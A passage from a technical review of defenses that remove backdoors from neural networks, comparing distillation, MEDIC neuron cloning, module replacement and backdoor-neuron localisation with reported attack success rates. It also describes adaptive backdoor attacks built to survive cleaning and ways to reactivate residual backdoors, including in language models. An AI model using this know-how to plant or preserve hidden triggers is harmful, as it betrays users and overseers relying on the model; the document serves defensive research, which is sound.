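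Pang and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate needs the suspect's full probabilities ("soft" labels) or only its top answer for each image ("hard" labels). On CIFAR-10, hard labels gave a lower mean ASR than soft labels (2.77% against 3.74%) but also lower accuracy (90.50% against 91.59%). The whole improvement in ASR came from the WaNet attack, where hard labels reduced ASR to 3.16%, compared with 9.86% for soft labels. Averaged over the other five attacks, ASR was very slightly higher with hard labels.

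This effect is much smaller than the one Mansurov and colleagues found in language models, where students that matched probabilities acquired far more of the backdoor than students trained on written answers. For most of these image triggers, the softened probabilities do not seem to transfer much of the backdoor. WaNet may be an exception, and a defender cannot know in advance whether the suspect model has a similar backdoor.

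Soft labels have a clearer advantage when the images come from another dataset. The suspect model must then assign CIFAR-10 classes to objects that belong to none of them, so a single hard label conveys little. With Tiny-ImageNet images, soft labels gave 91.06% accuracy, compared with 88.77% for hard labels.

### Cleaning with images from elsewhere

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Removing Backdoor Behaviors with Unlabeled Data*, a workshop version of the work, that the unlabelled images may not need to resemble those the model was trained on. They report results comparable to those of labelled methods even with only such out-of-distribution images, but the detailed results are more mixed. The table gives the ASR that remained after cleaning CIFAR-10 models with four sets of images. The first three sets had 2,500 images each, and the fourth, Tiny-ImageNet++, is a more varied set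 of 20,000 images in 1,000 classes that Pang and colleagues assembled from ImageNet.

| Attack | Before cleaning | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.93% | 3.00% | 11.30% | 4.47% | 3.03% |
| Blended | 100.00% | 4.90% | 6.68% | 61.75% | 11.87% |
| IAB | 91.35% | 1.96% | 1.62% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| LC | 99.55% | 1.81% | 3.49% | 1.95% | 1.46% |
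| SIG | 95.09% | 0.91% | 0.98% | 14.58% | 17.79% |
| WaNet | 97.15% | 9.86% | 83.89% | 7.62% | 22.60% |
| Mean ASR | 97.18% | 3.74% | 17.99% | 15.32% | 9.71% |
| Mean clean accuracy | 92.74% | 91.59% | 82.59% | 91.06% | 91.99% |

Most of the cells are low, so outside images often work. The two large failures, Blended with Tiny-ImageNet and WaNet with traffic signs, depend on the particular pairing of images and trigger, not simply on the images being unfamiliar. Traffic signs look less like CIFAR-10 photographs than Tiny-ImageNet images do, and using them lowered the surrogate's accuracy by about nine points, but they still removed Blended well. Tiny-ImageNet images also removed WaNet well.

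That pattern fits Pang and colleagues' suggestion that some outside images resemble the trigger. For example, the simple circles and triangles of traffic signs may resemble the effect of warping. Hard labels did not prevent the failures. They left Blended at 69.48% with Tiny-ImageNet, so the backdoor can survive without the finer detail in the probabilities.

The other possibility is that training on the outside images did not overwrite backdoor weights the surrogate kept from the suspect model. An experiment with a surrogate that starts with none of the suspect's weights would help test this.

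Using more varied images seems to help. When Pang and colleagues drew a fixed total of 2,000 images from more classes, the ASR tended to fall. Tiny-ImageNet++ also had the lowest mean ASR of the outside sets, though its ASR was higher than Tiny-ImageNet's on SIG and WaNet.

The Blended failure did not show up in clean accuracy, which was 92.88% for the surrogates trained on Tiny-ImageNet and 93.16% for those trained on CIFAR-10. The backdoors that Lee and colleagues built to exploit the same weakness kept an attack success rate above 96% after distillation.

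### Later methods, and what they require

Several later methods also use distillation, but some of them ask the defender for things that a person who has only downloaded a model would not have. BeDKD, the method of Wu and colleagues, needs a few labelled clean samples and access to the poisoned training set. It works in three stages:

1. Wu and colleagues make a copy of the suspect text classifier and train it on clean samples with deliberately wrong labels. An added distillation loss keeps the copy close to the suspect in other respects. The copy loses its normal ability but largely keeps the backdoor.
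2. They run the training set through both models. On clean samples the two disagree, and on poisoned samples they still agree, so close agreement marks a sample as probably poisoned.
3. A second copy of the suspect becomes the student. It alternates between matching the suspect on clean samples and moving away from the suspect's answers on the poisoned ones.

With 320 clean samples per class and 32 poisoned samples, the mean ASR on film reviews fell from 95.95% to 1.79%, with no loss of accuracy. Results on two other text collections were similar. The student starts with all of the suspect model's weights, and ordinary distillation from the same starting point barely changed the model. The poisoned samples change the outcome because they provide a direct training signal against the backdoor.

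The clean samples can come from a different dataset. When Wu and colleagues used text from another hate-speech collection to clean an offensive-tweet classifier, the mean ASR was 1.02%. Outside data is less risky here than in Pang and colleagues' method, because removal doesn't depend on clean inputs alone. But someone who has the model without its training data can't use this method.

The method in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) requires the trigger, or at least a reconstruction of it, so it shares the main weakness of trigger reconstruction. Masked diffusion models write by filling in masked positions over several steps, instead of producing one word after another. The method uses two copies of the poisoned model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives a prompt without the trigger, and the student receives the prompt both with and without it. Training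 pushes the student to give the teacher's ordinary answer in both cases. The prompts need no labels.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes a defence for models that sort images into groups without labels. It doesn't need the trigger or poisoned samples, but it does need a teacher model trained without poisoned data to guide the repair of the poisoned model. A defender who had such a teacher for the same task could often use it instead of repairing the poisoned model.

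Two studies of image encoders come closer to the situation of a defender who has only the suspect model and some clean data. An encoder turns an image into a list of features that other people use to build classifiers, so one backdoored encoder can affect many systems. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) trains a student encoder from scratch to reproduce the features of a poisoned teacher. It uses attention maps to favour the benign features, because a student that copies everything may copy the backdoor too.

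*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) instead repairs the teacher before distilling from it, much as NAD does. It compares four repair methods on encoders whose backdoors worked 99.73% of the time on average. Plain fine-tuning produced the best teacher, with a loss of 7.89% in performance on later tasks. The other three repairs, which were more elaborate, led to losses of between 11.83% and 16.36%.

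## Copying the model neuron by neuron

A surrogate trained from random weights on a few thousand images is usually too inaccurate to use, even with the suspect model's outputs as a guide. Xu and colleagues designed MEDIC to give the surrogate much more to copy than those outputs.

In MEDIC, the surrogate has the same structure as the suspect model and trains on a small set of clean, labelled images. It learns both to classify them correctly and to reproduce the activations of the suspect model's internal neurons. The loss weights each neuron in proportion to its importance for the given image. Xu and colleagues rely on this weighting to keep the backdoor out.

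### Why both networks have the same structure

Distillation from outputs works between networks of different designs, since both produce one score per class. Internal activations are harder to match because two networks trained separately on the same photographs may both contain a neuron that responds to red edges, but in different positions. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the surrogate the suspect model's exact structure and training each of its neurons to reproduce the neuron in the same position. They treat every position in every channel as a separate neuron, and they match the outputs of all convolutional, normalisation and fully connected layers.

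Copying activations provides far more training signal per image than distilling from outputs. For each CIFAR-10 image, a distillation student has ten logits to match, while a MEDIC surrogate has 16,384 activations to match in a single layer with 16 channels of 32 × 32. In a test on one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, Xu and colleagues found that copying activations on 2% of the training images barely lowered accuracy, but training from scratch and distilling from outputs both lowered it noticeably.

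The same abundance of signal explains why a copy that is too exact includes the backdoor. In the first layer of a typical image network, each channel computes its value at each position from a 3 × 3 patch of pixels in three colours, using 27 weights. One 32 × 32 image yields 1,024 equations for those 27 unknowns. If the patches are varied enough, only the suspect model's weights satisfy all the equations. The second layer then receives the same inputs in both networks, so the same argument applies to it and to each later layer.

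A surrogate that matched every activation exactly would therefore recover most of the suspect model's weights. The exceptions are weights that have no effect on clean images, such as those leading out of a neuron that is zero on every clean image. A backdoor that depended only on such weights would not be copied. But some of the backdoor channels that Lee and colleagues measured were active on clean images, so a defender can't count on copying to remove the backdoor.

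### The loss and the importance weights

Some neurons take values in the hundreds and others vary by a fraction of 1. To put them on a common scale, Xu and colleagues divide each mismatch by the neuron's standard deviation on clean images, $\sigma_i$. With $t$ for the suspect model and $s$ for the surrogate, as before, the cloning loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_i w_i(x)\left(\frac{f^{t}_i(x)-f^{s}_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2\right]$$

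Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$, and the weight $w_i(x)$ is the neuron's importance for that image. The weight combines two measures taken from the suspect model.

One measure is how unusual the neuron's activation is, in standard deviations from its mean $\mu_i$. The other is how strongly the neuron affects the classification loss $\ell$, which is the size of the gradient $g_i = \sigma_i\,\partial \ell/\partial f^t_i$. (The published formula leaves out the absolute-value sign, but the text describes the gradient's magnitude.) A softmax, the same step that turns logits into probabilities, converts each measure into a set of weights that add up to 1, and the importance is their geometric mean:

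$$a(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\tau\,\frac{|f^t(x)-\mu|}{\sigma}\right), \qquad b(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\tau\,|g(x)|\big), \qquad w_i(x) = \sqrt{a_i(x)\,b_i(x)}$$

The geometric mean is high only when both $a_i$ and $b_i$ are high. The parameter $\tau$ is also called a temperature, but it works in the opposite direction from the distillation temperature $T$. It multiplies instead of dividing, so a higher $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer neurons. At $\tau = 0$, all neurons count equally.

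The full procedure is as follows:

1. Create a network with the suspect model's structure and random weights.
2. Run the clean images through the suspect model to estimate each neuron's mean and standard deviation.
3. For each batch of images, run both networks and compute the importance of every neuron for every image.
4. Add the ordinary classification loss to $\lambda$ times the cloning loss, and adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the total.
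5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 60 epochs, then use the surrogate in place of the suspect model.

Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 and report that cleaning a model usually takes about 15 minutes. The method uses the true labels twice, in the surrogate's classification loss and in the gradients $g_i$, so it does not suit a defender who has only unlabelled images.

### An example with three neurons

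Suppose a traffic-sign network has three neurons. Neuron A responds to red octagons, neuron B to a metallic texture, and neuron C to the attacker's yellow square. On a clean photograph of a stop sign, with $\tau = 5$, the weights work out like this (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| | A (octagon) | B (texture) | C (backdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on this image | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
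| Mean on clean images | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Size of gradient | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Activation weight $a$ | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| Impact weight $b$ | 0.690 | 0.057 | 0.254 |
| Importance $w$ | 0.828 | 0.019 | 0.006 |

Neuron C has a large gradient because the attacker has connected it strongly to the output. The gradient alone would give it about a quarter of the weight. But C is close to its usual value on this image, so its importance is only 0.006, about 1/150 of A's, and training does little to make the surrogate copy it.

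With equal weights, C would have as much influence on the loss as A. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because an error of 0.1 in C then adds as much to the loss as an error of 2 in A. The surrogate would have to reproduce C's faint responses to slightly yellow patches as accurately as A's responses to octagons, and it could learn to detect the trigger from those faint responses.

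Xu and colleagues recompute the weights for each image because a neuron may serve both the backdoor and the normal task, and they want the surrogate to copy such a neuron on images where it helps with the normal task. This is risky because clean images may partly activate the trigger detector. Suppose a yellow van raises C to 0.5, which is 3.8 standard deviations above its mean, while A and B stay within one standard deviation of their means. If the gradients do not change, C's importance on that image rises to about 0.50, and the surrogate has to copy C's response to yellow.

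### How much the weights matter

When Xu and colleagues left out the importance weights, the surrogates still had an average attack success rate of 36%. With the weights, the average over nine attacks was about 8%. This is the clearest measurement in an image model of the harm from copying too closely, because the surrogates were randomly initialized in both cases and the backdoor could only have come through the copied activations.

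Copying without weighting, from a random start, still removed much of the backdoors' effect. It did about as well as the five rival methods in the same study, which ended with average ASRs between 31% and 48%. In NAD, by contrast, matching raw activations left one backdoor almost intact, but the student there started from the backdoored weights.

Raising $\tau$ to 5 lowered the ASR by up to 70 points compared with equal weights, and lowered accuracy by at most 4 points. Part of this effect may come from a smaller cloning loss rather than from choosing the right neurons. The activation weights and the impact weights each add up to 1, but their geometric means add up to less than 1 unless the two sets agree. In the three-neuron example, they add up to 0.85. In a large network where the two measures favour different neurons, the total could be much lower, which would shrink the whole cloning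 loss relative to the classification loss and make the surrogate copy less of the model overall.

A test of $\lambda$ helps separate these effects. On a clean-label attack, raising $\lambda$ increased both clean accuracy and the ASR, as expected if closer copying transfers more of both. Raising $\lambda$ and $\tau$ together gave higher clean accuracy and a lower ASR. This suggests that the choice of neurons matters too, since the higher $\lambda$ makes up for a smaller total weight. On the same attack, using both criteria gave a better trade-off than using either alone.

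Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ so that the surrogate's test accuracy was comparable to the rival methods'. A defender could also choose $\tau$ by deciding how much accuracy to give up, but could not check how the choice affected the backdoor. The same problem applies to Pang and colleagues' re-initialisation ratios.

### Results against nine attacks

Xu and colleagues tested seven of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, using a small Wide ResNet (a standard image network) and 5% of the training images. One of these attacks, Reflection, overlays a faint reflection of another picture on the image. The other two attacks, Polygon and Filter, came from TrojAI, a public benchmark of backdoored models. Polygon pastes a coloured shape onto a traffic sign, and Filter applies an Instagram-style filter to the image. For these two, they used 0.5% of a larger training set. They compared their method with fine-tuning,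 fine-pruning (which prunes neurons and then fine-tunes), NAD, mode connectivity repair and Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The table's figures are averages over five runs, except those for the suspect models.

| Attack | ASR before | Fine-tuning | NAD | Lowest of the five rivals | MEDIC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after MEDIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 100.0% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 69.9% | 16.8% | 88.5% | 85.3% |
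| SIG | 94.5% | 68.3% | 55.8% | 41.9% | 1.5% | 86.9% | 84.4% |
| BadNets | 100.0% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| Reflection | 34.2% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 84.3% | 83.5% |
| WaNet | 96.5% | 13.2% | 6.1% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Polygon | 99.9% | 60.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 13.2% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Filter | 100.0% | 62.0% | 47.9% | 19.5% | 17.8% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Adaptive 1 | 79.3% | 37.1% | 38.0% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
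| Adaptive 2 | 98.5% | 94.9% | 58.5% | 24.4% | 4.3% | 85.9% | 84.2% |

In the published averages, MEDIC lowers the ASR by 79.5 points and accuracy by 2.3 points, while the other methods lower the ASR by 35.5 to 53.8 points. These figures match the table only if WaNet is left out. Over all nine attacks, the ASR reduction is 81.0 points for MEDIC and 40.8 to 58.0 for the other methods, so the omission doesn't inflate MEDIC's own reduction.

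MEDIC's large leads are on a few attacks that the rivals could not remove. For BadNets, plain fine-tuning left a slightly lower ASR than MEDIC did, and Reflection was a weak backdoor that several methods reduced to about the same level. Xu and colleagues explain that methods that change the network less have the advantage when a backdoor is shallow. On Filter, Adversarial Neuron Pruning came within two points of MEDIC, which is less than the variation between runs. But no single rival did well on every attack, and a defender who does not know the attack can't pick the rival that works best against it.

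The clean-label attack was the hardest to remove. The attacker distorts images of the target class until a network misclassifies them, adds a small patch, and keeps the correct labels. Because the object is now hard to recognise, a network trained on these images comes to rely on the patch. MEDIC lowered the ASR from 100% to 16.8%, far below any rival method. That is still too high to dismiss as ordinary error, since a network with 85% accuracy that spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes would choose the attacker's class less than 2% of the time. Some of the backdoor probably passed into the surrogate, even though the surrogate started from random weights and was trained only on clean images.

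Doubling the clean data to 10% of the training set reduced this figure to 6.9%. The ASR also fell on the four other attacks in that test. Pang and colleagues saw no such benefit when they doubled the number of images, but their surrogates kept most of the suspect model's weights. More data should matter more for a surrogate that has to learn everything from scratch.

Xu and colleagues also found that backdoors are much harder to remove if the attacker trained the network with data augmentation, that is, on randomly altered copies of each image. Without augmentation, fine-tuning lowered the ASR of the clean-label attack to 11.6% and MEDIC lowered it to 5.1%. On SIG, MEDIC left an ASR of 5.1%, higher than any of its five rivals. Testing with augmentation is fairer because an attacker can easily use it, but MEDIC's lead depends heavily on it.

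### Attacks designed to survive copying

The two adaptive attacks in the table exploit the fact that MEDIC copies whatever matters on clean images. In Adaptive 1, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects from different classes, so each part can appear in a clean photograph. In Adaptive 2, the attacker optimises the trigger to maximise the cloning loss, which makes it strongly activate neurons to which MEDIC assigns high importance.

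MEDIC removed most of both backdoors. Xu and colleagues argue that in Adaptive 1, the objects in the trigger do not matter for recognising the attacker's target class, so the surrogate does not learn to connect them to that class. In Adaptive 2, the surrogate copies the neurons that the trigger activates, but the clean images connect those neurons only to the correct classes. A third adaptive attack trains the suspect model so that triggered and clean images produce similar activations at every layer. MEDIC lowered this attack's ASR from 97.3% to 2.7%, while none of the four rival methods tested lowered it below 68.9%.

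In all three attacks, the defender's images presumably did not contain the complete trigger. The yellow van in the earlier example suggests a different attack, in which ordinary images activate both the trigger detector and its connection to the attacker's answer at once. The defense's success against Adaptive 1 and 2 does not carry over to that attack, because Xu and colleagues' explanation for Adaptive 2 depends on the clean data not containing the trigger.

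### What the generalisation bound covers

Xu and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much worse the surrogate can be than the suspect model on new clean inputs, a difference they call the regret. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ clean images,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f^{s})-\ell(f^{t})\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell(f^{s}(x_j))-\ell(f^{t}(x_j))\big] \;+\; 2\hat{R} \;+\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

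The loss $\ell$ is a margin loss, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises answers that are wrong or only narrowly right. The sum is the regret on the training images, which is usually close to zero. The last term allows for the chance that the sample of images is unrepresentative. For 2,500 images and $\delta = 0.05$, it comes to about 0.08, which is already more than the accuracy MEDIC loses in practice.

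The methods differ in $\hat{R}$, the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the possible differences in loss between the surrogate and the suspect model could fit random noise. $\hat{R}$ is small if training leaves the surrogate little freedom to differ from the suspect model. For a two-layer network, Xu and colleagues derive one bound on $\hat{R}$ from how far the logits can differ and another from how far the hidden neurons can differ. They use only the first bound for distillation from outputs, which restricts only the logits. Cloning also restricts the hidden neurons, so they use the smaller of the two bounds. They conclude that cloning always has the smaller upper bound, provided both methods match the logits equally well.

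The bound for cloning is never larger, but it may be equal. Even a smaller upper bound would not prove a smaller loss, because the true regret may lie well below either bound. The derivation for hidden neurons is algebra that applies to any two networks with this structure, including a distilled one. The argument for cloning therefore depends on the assumption that its hidden neurons end up closer to the suspect model's. This is plausible because the method trains them to be, and the accuracy measurements with 2% of the data are consistent with it.

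The bound does not help with removal, because every term in it concerns clean inputs. An exact copy of the suspect model has no training regret and no freedom to differ, so it gets the smallest possible bound even though it keeps the backdoor. Xu and colleagues present the bound as a result about copying and removal as an application of it, which is fair.

### The separate claim about removal

An appendix does contain a theorem about removal, but for a much simpler case. The network has two neurons just before its output, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and classifies an input by the sign of $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$. On clean inputs of the positive class, $z_1$ lies between 0.1 and 1 and $z_2$ between 0 and 0.1. The negative class has the same ranges with the signs reversed. The trigger makes the network classify a positive input as negative by setting $z_2$ to a large positive constant, so $w_2$ must be negative.

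A suspect model with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -0.5$ might classify every clean input correctly but have a trigger that sets $z_2$ to 3. A clean positive input with $z_1 = 0.8$ and $z_2 = 0.05$ scores 0.775. Adding the trigger lowers the score to $-0.7$, so the network gives the attacker's answer.

The surrogate starts with both weights at zero. The true labels push $w_2$ upwards, because $z_2$ has the same sign as the correct class on clean inputs. Matching the suspect model's score eventually pulls $w_2$ towards $-0.5$. Under the theorem, the surrogate never learns the backdoor if $\lambda$, the strength of the copying, stays below a certain limit. Fine-tuning has no such guarantee because it starts with $w_2$ at $-0.5$ and may not move it far enough.

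In this example, the total loss is minimised at a positive $w_2$ when $\lambda = 1$, so the backdoor is gone. When $\lambda = 100$, the minimum is at a $w_2$ of about $-0.46$, and the trigger still works on every positive input. Both surrogates classify all clean inputs correctly. The guarantee therefore comes from the random start and the true labels, and holds only while the copying is too weak to override them.

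The theorem also leaves out most of MEDIC. Its surrogate uses fixed features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, instead of learning its own, and it matches only the final score. The guarantee doesn't involve the importance weights, though the appendix argues separately that they would favour $z_1$ over $z_2$ in this setting if $\tau$ is high enough. Neither the theorem nor the appendix's argument gives a defender a safe value of $\lambda$ or $\tau$ for a real network.

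### Later evidence

Independent tests of MEDIC seem scarce. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* compares sixteen removal methods over 122,236 experiments, but its survey omits MEDIC. It finds that most newer methods do not improve substantially on two early ones across varied settings, which is a reason for caution about any method tested mainly by its designers. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences, reports methodological problems serious enough to undermine confidence in published results.

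Results for the rival methods depend heavily on the set-up. *UNIT* (2024), which proposes a defence that caps unusually high activations, tests seven existing methods, including NAD but not MEDIC, on CIFAR-10 with the same share of clean data, 5%. On the clean-label attack, NAD left an ASR of 4.42% in *UNIT*, compared with 95.9% in Xu and colleagues' experiments and 52.74% in Pang and colleagues'. The networks and backdoor training differed. MEDIC's largest advantage is on this attack, so that advantage could change a great deal under another team's conditions.

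A defender who uses MEDIC loses 2.3 points of accuracy, but that loss may have little to do with the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, point out that a defence may lower the accuracy of any network, whether or not it has a backdoor. They ran eight defences on BadNets-style models and on twins trained the same way with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. Seven of the eight lowered the twins' accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined them. They did not test MEDIC, but a method that rebuilds a network from 5% of the data would probably lower a clean model's accuracy too.

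Other researchers could check much of this because Xu and colleagues have released their code and six of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, including those for the clean-label attack and both adaptive attacks. The scripts do not cover the Polygon and Filter models.

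## Replacing only the suspect part

Pang and colleagues re-initialise about a fifth of the suspect model's weights, and MEDIC rebuilds the whole network. Both methods discard useful knowledge unrelated to the backdoor. If the backdoor is in one part of the network, the defender could replace only that part.

### The procedure

Write the suspect model as $f(x) = h(m(e(x)))$, where $m$ is the suspect part, $e$ is everything before it and $h$ is everything after it. The defender then works in five steps:

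1. Locate $m$.
2. Run clean inputs through the suspect model and record what enters the part, $u = e(x)$, and what leaves it, $v = m(u)$.
3. Train a new module $s$, starting from random weights, to minimise $\mathbb{E}\,\|s(u)-v\|^2$ over these pairs.
4. Insert $s$ in place of $m$, so that the network computes $h(s(e(x)))$.
5. Check the clean accuracy of the whole network, or its fidelity if the inputs have no labels.

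The substitute has less to learn than a whole-network surrogate, and it often has more training examples. In a language model, for example, a module called an MLP processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, so a thousand prompts of 200 tokens each give 200,000 training pairs for one MLP's substitute.

Whether the backdoor is removed depends on which part the defender replaces. In the earlier two-stage toy model, a surrogate for the first stage learned to measure the trigger, so the backdoor still worked. A linear surrogate for the second stage would remove it. Its training data would contain only trigger strengths between 0 and 0.3, where the correct output is always $x$, so it would learn to ignore the trigger. The defender therefore has to replace the part that turns the trigger signal into the attacker's answer, without knowing which part that is.

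*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reports that purifying a model with clean images whose content differs strongly from the training data can lower accuracy and make the remaining ASR unstable. It proposes training a transformation that alters such images until the suspect model classifies them correctly. A defender could record the suspect part's behavior on the altered images, but the transformation might add trigger-like features to images of the attacker's class, because trigger reconstruction also alters images until the suspect model chooses a given class.

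Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but none of the studies below runs all five steps on a suspect model without triggered inputs. A published test of the full procedure may exist, but the evidence here comes only from tests of its parts.

### How a local error grows

No substitute is exact. If its output is $v + \varepsilon$ instead of $v$, the later layers receive the error $\varepsilon$ and pass it on. Let $L_k$ be the most that the $k$-th later layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Then

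$$\|h(v+\varepsilon)-h(v)\| \;\le\; L_1 L_2 \cdots L_n\,\|\varepsilon\|$$

Over ten layers, the error can grow about sixfold if each layer stretches differences by a factor of 1.2, or shrink to about a third if the factor is 0.9. These are worst cases, since a real error rarely points in the most stretched direction at every layer. But the training loss in step 3 weights all directions equally, so a substitute with a small local loss can still be inaccurate in the few directions that the later layers amplify. MEDIC's importance weights partly address this by using gradients.

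Replacing several parts adds another problem. If the defender trains the second substitute on activations from the original network, the inputs it receives in the repaired network will differ from its training data because they contain the first substitute's error. The defender can avoid this mismatch by inserting the first substitute, recording the second part's inputs again, and training the second substitute on those.

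Lamparth and Reuel (2023) report results consistent with this in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. They replaced MLPs in tiny three-layer language models with much simpler modules. In one model, replacing the first-layer MLP raised the validation loss from 5.46 to 6.25, about a third of the way back to an untrained model's 7.97. Replacing the third-layer MLP left the loss at 5.46. These results don't establish that error growth caused the difference, because the first MLP may compute something that a simple module cannot copy.

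The errors from replacing separate MLPs need not add up. With both MLPs replaced, the loss was 6.06, lower than with only the first replaced. Lamparth and Reuel had tuned the replacements to match the model's behaviour, so the later replacement may have compensated for part of the earlier one's error.

### Training the network again after insertion

The defender can encourage this compensation by training the whole network on clean inputs once the substitute is in place. The later layers then adjust to the substitute's errors, and the loss penalizes only errors that affect the output.

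Joint training can also bring the backdoor back. The untouched layers may still detect the trigger, and if some clean inputs partly activate that detector, matching the suspect model's outputs trains the network to restore the missing connection, as in the earlier worked example. Training on true labels is safer. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a model with a very low ASR after cleaning may still hold features of the backdoor. An attacker can use those features to reactivate the backdoor, and one version of the attack requires only queries to the model.

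In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) try to limit this risk when repairing attention heads, the parts of a language model that set how strongly each token draws on the others. They first move the attention patterns of suspicious heads closer to the average pattern of safe ones, which lowers accuracy. They then fine-tune on a few clean samples to recover it, with a learning rate of 0.0002 for safe heads and 0.000005 for suspicious ones.

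Fine-tuning after alignment lowered the ASR further in 29 of the 32 tested combinations of model, task and attack. For a BadNets-style attack on a sentiment classifier, it raised accuracy from 83.39% to 91.09% and lowered the ASR from 18.36% to 11.23%. Fine-tuning without alignment left ASRs between 31% and 69%. The ablation did not include ordinary fine-tuning after alignment, so we cannot tell from it how much the unequal learning rates matter.

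### Finding the part without the trigger

A defender with triggered inputs could easily locate the backdoor by running each input with and without the trigger and seeing which neurons' activations changed. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) treat this change as the ideal measure and describe most methods for locating backdoors as attempts to estimate it from clean data.

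A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the nonlinear step. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of each channel's pre-activations from training. If the training set was poisoned, triggered images affect those figures. For example, a neuron's pre-activation might have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 5 and variance 1 on triggered ones. If a tenth of the training images were poisoned, the stored mean would be 0.5 and the stored variance 3.25. The defender would measure a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean images and notice the difference.

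This needs only the weights and some unlabelled images, but it is easy to defeat. If one image in a thousand were poisoned, the stored variance would be about 1.02. A dishonest supplier could also recompute the statistics on clean images before releasing the network. Language models usually normalise each token separately and don't store these statistics.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning assumes that a backdoor neuron is already close to forcing the attacker's class, so a small perturbation is enough to cause wrong answers. The defender needs labelled clean images to measure the resulting errors. A neuron that matters for ordinary classification may also be sensitive to perturbation.

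Iwahana and colleagues compared several methods of locating the suspect part of a network, using six attacks and giving each method 5% of the training data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) remaining after each method's own pruning or fine-tuning, so it measures only indirectly how well each one locates that part.

| Sign of a backdoor neuron (method) | CIFAR-10, mean ASR | CIFAR-10, worst attack | Traffic signs, mean ASR | Traffic signs, worst attack |
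|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive on clean data (Fine-Pruning) | 19.57% | 100.00% | 65.36% | 100.00% |
| Large weights (Channel Lipschitzness Pruning) | 29.33% | 100.00% | 51.96% | 100.00% |
| Sensitive to perturbation (Adversarial Neuron Pruning) | 49.34% | 100.00% | 59.39% | 100.00% |
| Reconstructed latent change (Iwahana and colleagues) | 2.43% | 10.88% | 2.39% | 7.06% |

The first three methods each removed some backdoors almost completely and left others untouched. On CIFAR-10, Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 1.48% but left Blended's at 91.12%. Pruning neurons with large weights did worst on WaNet. It cut clean accuracy to 10.23%, no better than guessing, and the network still gave the attacker's answer on every triggered image.

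**Reconstructed latent changes.** Iwahana and colleagues' own method works on the latent representation, the output of the layer just before the final classification layer. For each class $k$, they compute the smallest shift $d_k$ that would make the network assign every clean image to that class. With $r_i$ for the latent representation of image $i$ and $w_k$ for the final layer's weights for class $k$, the problem is

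$$d_k = \arg\min_{d}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top (r_i+d)\ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\neq k$$

This problem has a single best solution, which standard software can find. Poisoning pulls the attacker's class closer to all the others, so its shift should be unusually short. On CIFAR-10, that shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than average, while the next shortest was never more than 0.55 below average. The defender then fine-tunes the model with true labels to give the right answer even when an input's latent representation moves by $d_k$.

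The method resembles trigger reconstruction, but it looks for a change inside the network instead of a pattern in the pixels, so faint and image-specific triggers cause less difficulty. It still assumes one target class. If the target depended on the true class, a single shift might not stand out. The cut-off also varies by dataset: Iwahana and colleagues use 2 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but 3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet, where a clean model already had a class 2.45 standard deviations below the average.

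The method identifies the change that reaches the last hidden layer, but not the earlier layers that produced it, which a defender would need to know to replace only those parts. Iwahana and colleagues note that changes in earlier layers accumulate in the last one. A defender may not need to locate the backdoor, however. In the same comparison, SAU, a fine-tuning defence that does not look for backdoor neurons, left mean attack success rates of 1.14% and 0.09%, with accuracy one or two points lower.

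**Anomalous attention heads.** Jin and colleagues found that many heads in a backdoored language model attend to the same tokens when the trigger is present. They measured the similarity between pairs of heads in Llama2 models. For a BadNets-style trigger, the 99th percentile of this similarity was 0.91 on clean inputs and 0.99 on triggered ones. Their score combines this similarity with how strongly each head affects the loss.

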